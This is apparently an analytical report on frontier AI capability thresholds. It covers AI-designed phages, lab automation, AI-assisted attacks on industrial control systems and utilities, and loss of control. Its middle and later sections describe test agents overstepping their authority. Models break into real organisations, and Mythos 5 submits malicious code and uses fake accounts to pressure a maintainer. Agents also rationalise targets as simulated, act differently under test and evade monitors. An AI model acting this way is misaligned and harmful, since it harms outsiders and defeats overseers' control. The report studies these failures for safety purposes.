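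In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (September 2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported using Evo to design complete virus genomes. The viruses were phages, which infect bacteria, not people, and which doctors hope to use against antibiotic-resistant infections. The team started from a small, well-studied phage, generated many variations and tested about 300 of them in the laboratory. Sixteen worked, and several of those grew faster than the natural phage. A mixture of the designed phages overcame resistance in three strains of bacteria.

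About 5% of the tested designs worked, so the ability to run many tests mattered as much as the ability to design. If each design had an independent 5.3% chance of working, a team that could test only ten would have had a 42% chance of finding at least one that worked (1 − 0.947¹⁰).

The phages show that a design tool can help experts make a working virus with a genome not found in nature. But the work falls well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the new threat to be highly dangerous. It also doesn't show that the method would work for viruses that infect people, who are far more complicated hosts than bacteria. Evo's developers sensibly left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, but its weights are public, and someone with suitable data and skill could train a copy further.

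### An agent at the controls

King and his colleagues did the skilled work around Evo themselves. They chose the starting phage, trained the model further, decided which designs to keep and interpreted the results. A general agent could take over some of this, since much of it is writing code, running software and reading papers. That would let more people use the design tool without making the tool itself more powerful.

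This makes it harder to decide which model to rate. The design tool can't hold a conversation or plan a project, and the general agent may be poor at designing molecules, so each could stay below a threshold when tested alone that the two would cross together. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers this case fairly well because it refers to a model "connected to tools and equipment". CB-2 could also cover it if testers gave the agent the best available design tools before judging whether it could replace a specialist. Safeguards on the agent would still help, because a novice might be unable to run the design tool without it, but they would do less to stop an expert who could.

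The equipment can also be automated. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory to find a cheaper way to produce a harmless protein. The model proposed experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 reaction mixtures had been tested, the protein's production cost had fallen by 40%.

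The result shows that a model can run a long cycle of real experiments, but the task was narrow. People had chosen the goal and built the system, and staff still had to handle materials and help improve the procedure. OpenAI's Critical condition requires a model to complete the whole cycle, from design to finished threat, without human intervention. Improving one step of a well-understood process is much easier, because the robots can measure success automatically and a failed mixture costs little.

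### Whether laboratory work is still the barrier

Many biologists argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle to making a weapon. On this view, a would-be attacker mostly lacks hands-on laboratory skill, suitable materials and a place to work, and a model can't supply any of them. The best evidence for this is the laboratory trial, in which only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks even though they had free materials, good equipment and about 150 hours. A real attacker would also have to find materials and avoid attracting attention.

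In the same trial, however, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Some skills that experts regard as hard to learn without a teacher may be easier than they think.

Those who think the barrier is falling mainly argue that an attacker could pay for laboratory skill instead of learning it. Contract laboratories already do experiments for customers, and an agent could help a novice describe the work, understand the results and plan what to do next. This argument is plausible, but neither uplift study tested it. It also holds only if the laboratory's staff would carry out dangerous work without asking what it was for. Checks on customers and orders matter more as agents improve, because they still work when the customer has excellent technical advice.

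Much of the disagreement depends on who the attacker is. Measured evidence suggests that laboratory work is a serious barrier for novices, at least when they use models from mid-2025. Trained scientists have already overcome most of that barrier, so a model that supplied specialist expertise they lacked could help them more than it would help a novice.

In a more informative trial, novices with a current agent and access to an automated laboratory would try to make a harmless product from start to finish. If about 6% succeeded again, the case for the barrier would be much stronger. A success rate of 40% would mean the machines had replaced much of the skill the students in Massachusetts lacked.

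## Operating physical machinery

Besides laboratory robots, an agent can operate pumps, generators and production lines through the computers that control them, either with the owner's consent or by breaking in. A person can also connect an agent to a robot or vehicle and let the agent direct its movements. An attacker's main difficulty in a power station or waterworks is getting access, because the machinery already runs well. When a robot's owner gives the agent access from the start, the difficulty is moving the robot accurately.

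### Control loops and late corrections

A waterworks keeps a tank full with a control loop. A sensor measures the water level, a controller compares it with the target, a pump adds water to close the gap, and the cycle starts again. In the simplest version, if the target level is *r* and the measured level at time *t* is *h*(*t*), the controller sets the pump's flow to

*u*(*t*) = *K* × (*r* − *h*(*t*)),

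where *K* determines how strongly the pump reacts. The flow slows as the tank fills and stops at the target. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, sturdy computer that repeats this cycle many times a second. Staff watch and command the PLCs through supervisory software in a control room.

A language model is usually too slow for that cycle, so an agent in a plant would normally change the target or switch equipment on and off, and leave the rest to the PLC. An agent that steers a machine directly adds its own delay to the loop. If a cart moves at 2 metres a second and the model takes three seconds to produce each command, the cart travels 6 metres before the command arrives.

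Late corrections matter more here than in most software because a physical process can't be restored from a backup. If an agent opens a drain valve five minutes late, it can't put back the water that has already overflowed. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions a recent French case, which it does not link to AI, in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires. Restoring the refrigerators' settings would not make spoiled food safe to sell.

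### One command, three pumps

Suppose an agent has to fill a tank that has room for 10,000 litres, using a pump that delivers 500 litres a minute. It misreads the tank's size and sets the pump to run for 30 minutes instead of 20. The table shows the result for a simulated pump, a real pump with a float switch (a mechanical device that cuts the power when the water reaches the top) and a real pump without one. The costs are invented, and the example assumes the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 fillings.

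| Pump | What happens after 20 minutes | Cost of the mistake | Average cost per filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A number in a file goes too high | Nothing | Nothing |
| Real, with a float switch | The pump stops and a worker has to restart it | $50 | 5 cents |
| Real, without a float switch | 5,000 litres flood the pump room | $40,000 | $40 |

The agent's ability, its command and its error rate are the same in every row. Even an unreliable switch helps a great deal. If it fails one time in a hundred, the average cost per filling is

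0.001 × (0.99 × $50 + 0.01 × $40,000) ≈ $0.45,

about 1% of the cost without a switch.

The float switch also works regardless of the agent's instructions or permissions. A maximum running time set in the PLC's software would catch a mistake just as well, but an intruder with permission to edit that software might remove the limit. A test on the simulated pump could therefore measure how well an agent runs pumps, but the damage from its mistakes would depend on the equipment at each site.

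### Tests on industrial control systems

AISI tests industrial attacks in a simulation called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested, in April 2026, could not complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross first, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage.

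A newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the same version completed the 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten. If every step were equally hard, these rates would imply about 84% reliability per step on Cooling Tower (0.3^(1/7)) and 98% on the corporate network (0.6^(1/32)). The steps in Cooling Tower are either harder or bigger, since a "step" is not a standard unit. The ranges also favour the attacker, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

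The newest models would probably get through the ordinary network more often. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a fictional research company's hardened network with no planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). No human defenders were present, and a misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended. Despite its name, Zero Energy tests attacks on office computers rather than energy equipment, so the results are weak evidence of what the models could do with a turbine.

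Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested only the ability to plan. It gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective, for a total of 2,520 attempts. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of their attempts. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three others, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36%, and the best American open-weight model in 5%.

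With that many attempts, chance explains little of the gap between the models. What counts as success is less clear. Yeni Şafak reports that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the model did not have. It also reports that Frenos did not claim to show that models could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

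The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated Virginia laboratory that imitates a factory. The laboratory has hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The firm gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents, and they met all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. In the final test, a model found the arm, took administrative control and moved it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) adds that the models mostly relied on the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could. The main change was speed, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

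Some defences worked for a while, but the models often found a way around them. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. In another test, a model changed what the control-room screens displayed. Operators correct a process according to what they see, so a false reading could lead them to make things worse. But Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* cautions that the test did not show a real operator being deceived by false measurements.

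Meeting all eight objectives doesn't show how often the models' attempts succeeded, because a model that needed five tries at each would have met them too. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment and did not name the models. Eurasia Review calls for independent replication. A person also approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. The results are good evidence that current models can operate unfamiliar industrial equipment, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed in a plant whose staff were trying to stop them.

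### Attempts on real utilities

In January 2026 an unknown attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Gambit Security later recovered the attacker's files, and Dragos, an industrial security firm, analysed more than 350 of them, most of which were AI-written scripts. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker asked Claude to explore the network, and Claude identified a server that connected the office computers to the utility's industrial systems. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems and no real knowledge of them.

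Claude generated lists of likely passwords and ran an automated attack on the server's login page, but none of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the control systems. OpenAI's models played a smaller part. The company told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

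Dragos concluded that AI had sped up the attack and made the industrial systems easier to notice, but had not provided a new way of attacking them. This is plausible, though nobody can know how far the same attacker would have got without a model. The case also shows the risk of relying on an attacker's ignorance for protection, because Claude supplied the missing knowledge within hours.

*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 19 August 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, against controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies thought the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, according to Infosecurity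 Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. They gave mostly familiar advice, including taking controllers off the public internet and installing security updates.

Attackers have caused physical damage with no publicly known help from AI. Help Net Security reported in October that over six months they had disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reported that a July attack hit the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota and showed signs of Iranian involvement. Capable groups evidently don't need AI to flood a town's waterworks, but it is unclear how many less capable groups could do so with its help.

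### Programming a robot dog

AI can also help people program robots, which doesn't require breaking into a system. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude Opus 4.1 took about half as long as the team without it. The model could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

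Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone, in three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, which included connecting to the robot's sensors, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model was roughly 19 and 38 times as fast, respectively, but these ratios are imprecise because each human time comes from one small team. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of people.

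The model failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it could not keep the ball on course by nudging it gently, noticing when it strayed and adjusting the next push. People steering the robot by hand managed this control loop after some practice. The human teams also failed to write a program for it, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do it with more time and better scaffolding.

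They also point out that none of the tasks involved the lowest level of robotic control, such as determining how the motors drive the legs. The manufacturer had already solved that problem. An agent that quickly learns to use a finished robot might still be unable to control an unfamiliar machine, though a finished robot is enough for many purposes.

### Whether physical action needs its own threshold

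OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate threshold for operating machinery. It says that a model with Critical cyber ability might damage industrial systems. The closest it comes to a physical threshold is the Critical condition in biology, which covers a model connected to laboratory equipment. Neither Anthropic's CB levels nor the hazard levels in November's unsigned federal proposal single out machinery.

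The argument for relying on cyber thresholds is that an agent without the owner's consent has to break in before it can operate any machinery. In the early failures on Cooling Tower and the failure in Monterrey, the attacker was stopped before reaching industrial equipment. Once inside Booz Allen's laboratory, the models mostly gave the machines ordinary commands, which suggests that getting in was a large part of the difficulty. The safeguards would also be much the same, since a developer can refuse, monitor or restrict requests to attack a power station as it does requests to attack a bank.

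This argument becomes weaker as models get better at breaking in. If every leading model can take over an office network, a cyber score no longer separates those that could go on to cause lasting damage from those that couldn't. Lasting damage may require understanding the physical process as well as the network, and a test that ends when the agent gains administrator rights doesn't measure understanding of the process.

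Supporters of a separate threshold can also point to agents that operate machinery with permission, such as the one that flooded the pump room, which needed no hacking skill. But a capability threshold is a poor remedy, because it would flag the most skilled agents, while a less skilled one is more likely to misread the size of a tank. The plant's owner knows which pumps have float switches and can limit the agent's permissions accordingly, which the model's developer usually can't do.

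For deliberate attacks on machinery, a separate test currently seems more useful than a separate threshold. Testers could start a model inside the industrial part of a simulated plant and report the result alongside its cyber rating. Mythos Preview's first failure on Cooling Tower left open whether it could attack the industrial systems once it reached them, and this test would have settled that. If models with similar cyber ratings got widely different results, developers would have good reason to write a physical threshold as well.

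Writing a capability threshold for robots would be harder, even leaving weapons aside. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, and a model controlling a robot dog with a beach ball could not. The same model might direct a forklift or a fleet of lorries, so the threshold would have to specify the machine as well as the ability. California's frontier AI act avoids this difficulty by describing the harm. If an agent ran someone down with a forklift without meaningful human oversight, it could meet the act's test for conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, but one forklift is unlikely to do enough harm to count as a catastrophic risk.

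## Acting without human direction

Most capability thresholds are based on what a model could do for a person with bad intentions, such as a novice who wants a virus or a gang that wants to hack more companies. But an agent might also cause harm when nobody has asked for it, for example by running someone down with a forklift. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI attacked real people and organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks.

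### Misuse and unprompted action

In the earlier formula for misuse, the expected harm depended on how many people tried to use a model for an attack. For unprompted action, every task counts. Suppose agents carry out *N* tasks a year, and let *q* be the chance that an agent attempts something harmful during a task. Let *m* be the share of attempts that monitoring misses, and *c* the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful harmful acts is

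*A* = *N* × *q* × *m* × *c*.

If agents perform 10 million tasks and make an attempt in one out of every 100,000, monitoring misses 10% of attempts, and half of attempts succeed, then *A*, the expected number of successful attempts that monitoring misses, is 5. A capability threshold concerns only the success rate, *c*, but two models with the same *c* can differ by a factor of a thousand in *q*, their propensity to make an attempt.

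Some safeguards against misuse do little about *q*. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help if the request was harmless, and neither do checks on customers if the customer is honest.

Propensity is also much harder to rule out than to find. If testers run an agent 500 times and see no harmful attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10 million tasks would produce 60,000 attempts. Testers can bring out rare behaviour sooner by making a bad choice more tempting than it would be in ordinary work, but they then learn little about how often the behaviour would occur there.

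### Autonomy and replication in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a single category for model autonomy. The 2025 version split it into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which have no levels.

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to "realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. It includes deceiving people when the plan requires it. AISI's Zero Energy test, the simulated company network that Astra took over, comes close to this description. The agents received only an objective, but the network had no real users for them to deceive. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

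Autonomous replication and adaptation means that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep growing, while committing illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether someone instructed the model or it acted on its own initiative. But it excludes cases that also use a tracked capability, so an agent that spread by hacking servers would probably belong under cybersecurity. An agent that paid for its own servers through fraud, for example, would still count.

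If a model has long-range autonomy and is also High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself. For replication, the listed response is to make replication a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then be writing the thresholds after a model had shown the ability, which is late for a danger that includes resisting shutdown.

Both definitions refer only to ability, although OpenAI mentions propensity in the neighbouring categories of sandbagging and undermining safeguards. A model that could run a whole attack but never does therefore has the same long-range autonomy as one that often does. Relying on ability is a cautious way to decide when safeguards are necessary, but it gives OpenAI no formal way to record that a new model is more inclined to overstep than the last one.

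### Three tiers for loss of control

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, which it calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

| Tier | Skill at long tasks | Ability to deceive or avoid detection | One of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
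| 1 | Reliable on complex, multi-step tasks, but short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow scenarios that prompt it heavily | May subtly underperform on a test when instructed to |
| 2 | Broadly equal to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Inserts hidden flaws in software that survive expert review |
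| 3 | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion | Acquires resources against active countermeasures |

Every tier describes both skill and stealth, and the framework doesn't explain how to rate a model that has one without the other. In the monitoring tests described earlier, Astra evaded some monitors when instructed to, but on sabotage tasks it did so only "sometimes", short of the "reliably" that Tier 2 specifies. Its stealth seems to fall between the first two tiers, while its hacking skill is well above Tier 1.

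An agent can also do serious unprompted harm without any stealth. If it breaks into another company and its own logs plainly record the break-in, the event is no evidence of whether it can evade monitoring, and would count for little under the tiers. The incidents of 2026 were partly of this kind.

### What agents did without authority in 2026

Three sets of incidents began with cybersecurity tests in which testers had told agents to attack something, so the main question is how far that authority extended.

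| Incident | Assigned task | What the agents did | Authority they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Difficult exploit problems from ExploitGym, inside OpenAI | Broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data | Hugging Face had not agreed to a test of its systems |
| Three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in July | Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests | Gained access to the organisations' systems | None of the three was an intended target |
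| AISI's tests, July | Break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden string | Took 19 out-of-scope actions, some against real people | AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists the first two along with the Medicare portal case. Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that both companies had found their models hacking real organisations during routine testing before release.

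The best figures come from the British case, in which UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found the 19 actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The institute had given the agents permission to use the live internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker might, but OpenAI explains that this did not authorise them to attack anything outside the simulated networks.

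The worst episode was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the real target is expected to install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the change. Mythos 5 also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants.

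The programmer Simon Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. He is right that both choices made it possible, but they don't explain why 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds, or why Mythos 5 overstepped much more often than Sol. The two models seem to differ in their propensity to overstep, or in how far each could get.

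None of the incidents came near the minimum for severe harm in either of OpenAI's documents, so they don't show that the thresholds are too high for catastrophes. But OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Astra, the first model to get that rating, was not involved. A model below the top threshold can evidently do things that its developer would never authorise. The hacking assignments alone don't explain the incidents, since the agent in the Medicare case was only looking up spending on medicines.

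### What models state and what they do

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues took the scaffold's summary of earlier work at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

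After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

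Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". In one common example, Mythos 5 saw that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were plain errors, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers suspect that training which rewards finishing the task is responsible, but they acknowledge that they don't know enough about the training to show it.

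The experiment shows that interviews are a poor test of propensity, because Mythos 5 would have said no if a developer had asked whether it would attack a stranger's software. Monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning is also less reliable, because a monitor may accept a false statement that the target is simulated. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents.

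### Two tests with opposite results

Two tests of unprompted attacks ranked Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders. One is OpenAI's test with planted targets, described earlier. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built the other at AISI after the summer's incidents and describe it in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
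|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest ExploitGym problems | 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed |
| Off-limits target | Two services planted in the test's own infrastructure | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| What counted | A substantial attack on a planted service | An attempt to deliver malicious code to a project |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
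| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Chance is not a good explanation for the reversal. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran AISI's test on eight models in November, Astra attacked in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. A few extreme scenarios did not produce the result either. Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs in the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave in early testing. If all 100 scenarios had five runs each, removing those ten would lower its overall rate only to about 30%. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so a difference in safeguards doesn't explain the reversal.

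The most plausible reason is that the tests offered different temptations. In OpenAI's test, the planted services held a second hidden string, so attacking them was a way to cheat. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on similar traps, but its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. In AISI's test, the open-source project was a possible route to the real target, so an agent could attack it and still be solving the assigned problem. A model could learn not to cheat but still be too willing to involve outsiders in a genuine solution. This fits OpenAI's account of Astra's remaining faults in programming work, which include "overeagerness to complete the task" and a tendency to read instructions too permissively.

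How clearly the testers stated the limits also mattered. AISI's normal instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra's attacks in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is still 8%, far too high for an agent with internet access. Unstated limits can't fully explain the reversal, because the limit in OpenAI's test was also unstated and Astra respected it.

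Ability may have contributed too. To complete the attack, an agent had to create an account under a false identity, get past checks meant to stop automated sign-ups and win over a maintainer. Runs often ended at the sign-up stage, so a more skilled model would score higher even with the same propensity. This probably helps explain the 0% that Souly and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.5, whose stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles. It explains less about Sol, whose stated reasons were mostly the task's scope or the harm.

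The figures from AISI and OpenAI could both be off if the models doubted that their surroundings were real. Another AI model generated everything the agents saw in AISI's test, and in November Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. AISI's figure would be too high if agents attacked more freely than they would in real life because they treated their victims as fictional. An agent may also behave better than usual when it suspects that its good behaviour is being tested, which would make OpenAI's figure too low. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

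Simulation awareness doesn't fully excuse Astra's attacks. It sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and it reported nonexistent errors in the simulation, once miscounting a 64-character code as 63 and treating this as a sign of fakery. An earlier, less realistic version of AISI's test produced attacks up to 12% of the time, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*. If disbelief were the main cause, greater realism should have lowered the rate, although AISI also changed other parts of the test.

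In the ten worst scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". It treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better only if somebody is there to answer, and many companies run agents with this kind of automatic reply.

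OpenAI's claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol is therefore too broad, though it is well supported for office work. In simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4% of tasks and Sol in 18.8%. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8% for Astra and 38.0% for Sol. A written policy on when to ask for approval lowered Sol's overall rate of harm to 8.0%, but Astra's only to 3.0%. In a replay of OpenAI's internal programming work, Astra also had about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that minor flags were almost as common as before, and takes this as a sign that training had suppressed particular faults without fixing their cause. That is possible, but OpenAI may instead have trained hardest against the faults that mattered most.

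AISI's result applies to a narrower situation, in which an agent that can reach the internet is stuck on a long hacking task. Few customers will put an agent in that position, but the agents of those who do can cause the most damage. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* makes a similar distinction, describing Astra as much safer than Sol for practical purposes but its deeper alignment as frightening.

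The simulated results do seem informative about real-world behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of AISI's simulated runs, far more than any other model, and it also had the highest rate on the live internet, at 21% of runs compared with 3% for Sol. Newer Anthropic models attacked in 1% of simulated runs or fewer. However, they also recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues were not confident that better alignment explained the improvement.

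This makes it hard to set a threshold for propensity. Astra would meet a rule such as "no unauthorised attacks in more than one run per thousand" on one test and fail it badly on the other. A developer could still use such tests as alarms, tightening supervision after a bad result on any of them without treating a good result as enough to permit anything.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

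Companies have firm thresholds for only one kind of unsupervised work, AI research. The concern is that if models do most of the work of building their successors, new abilities could appear faster than people can test them. OpenAI fears that its current oversight would then be too weak to keep the system under human control.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their position in 2024. This is hard to measure because a good assistant might double one researcher's output and barely help another whose experiments are waiting for computers. OpenAI illustrates the fivefold speed-up at the Critical level with the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks.

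Anthropic sets a lower threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress. The same step would take ten weeks at twice the 2024 speed, so a company would normally cross Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's Critical one. Both companies require the faster pace to be sustained, which makes sense because a lucky idea or a delivery of new chips could speed up progress for a single quarter.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Its finding was nevertheless that the doubling had not occurred. Those two statements are compatible. If a model takes over a share *f* of the work and does it in no time at all, and the rest goes no faster, the overall speed rises by a factor of

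1 / (1 − *f*).

For *f* = 0.26, the speedup is about 1.35 times. Doubling the speed would require *f* = 0.5, and OpenAI's fivefold figure would require *f* = 0.8. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since experiments still need computing time.

METR's October estimate of about twice the former rate seems to contradict Anthropic's finding, but the two may cover different months, and "sustained" is open to interpretation. METR's range is also wide enough to include both the calculated 1.35, near its lower end, and values clearly above the threshold. On present evidence, a person could reasonably conclude either that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't, which is troubling because crossing it is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards.

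The figure is also less reliable because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so any bias they have in judging Claude's contribution affects the result. Deciding whether Claude "led" the work also requires a judgement about where supervision ends. Anthropic has an incentive to report a high figure because it advertises the product, but also an incentive to report a low one because crossing a threshold brings new duties.

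A company also can't rely on asking its models how the research went. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating, which it defines as out-of-scope actions, attempted it, and that the models did not reliably disclose it when asked. Deliberate sabotage of research would be more worrying, and there is some older evidence on it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, placed four models in a simulated AI company as coding assistants and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which did far less of Anthropic's research than Claude does now.

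A better measurement would not be very expensive. Outside researchers could take a random sample of Anthropic's projects, rate who led each one without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how often their ratings matched Claude's. They would need access to confidential work, but they could publish the rate of agreement without revealing any of that work.

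## When a software tool becomes a weapon

The agents that attacked strangers' systems in 2026 used skills that security companies sell. A bank may pay outsiders to break into its network and report how they did it, and an agent that can do this for the bank can also do it for a thief. Such an agent is dual use, meaning useful for both peaceful and harmful ends. (Export officials use the phrase more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses.) Whether the agent is also a weapon matters because governments ban some weapons, license the export of others and have to check new ones before their armed forces use them.

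### A model trained to attack with permission

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a model for this kind of work, a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to "find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities" while keeping to the limits researchers set. OpenAI rates it Critical, its top cyber level, and at first offered it only to selected customers it had approved.

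The best outside evidence that GPT-6 Cyber helps defenders comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Firefox's developers had already used several generations of earlier models to harden the browser, so the easier flaws were probably gone.

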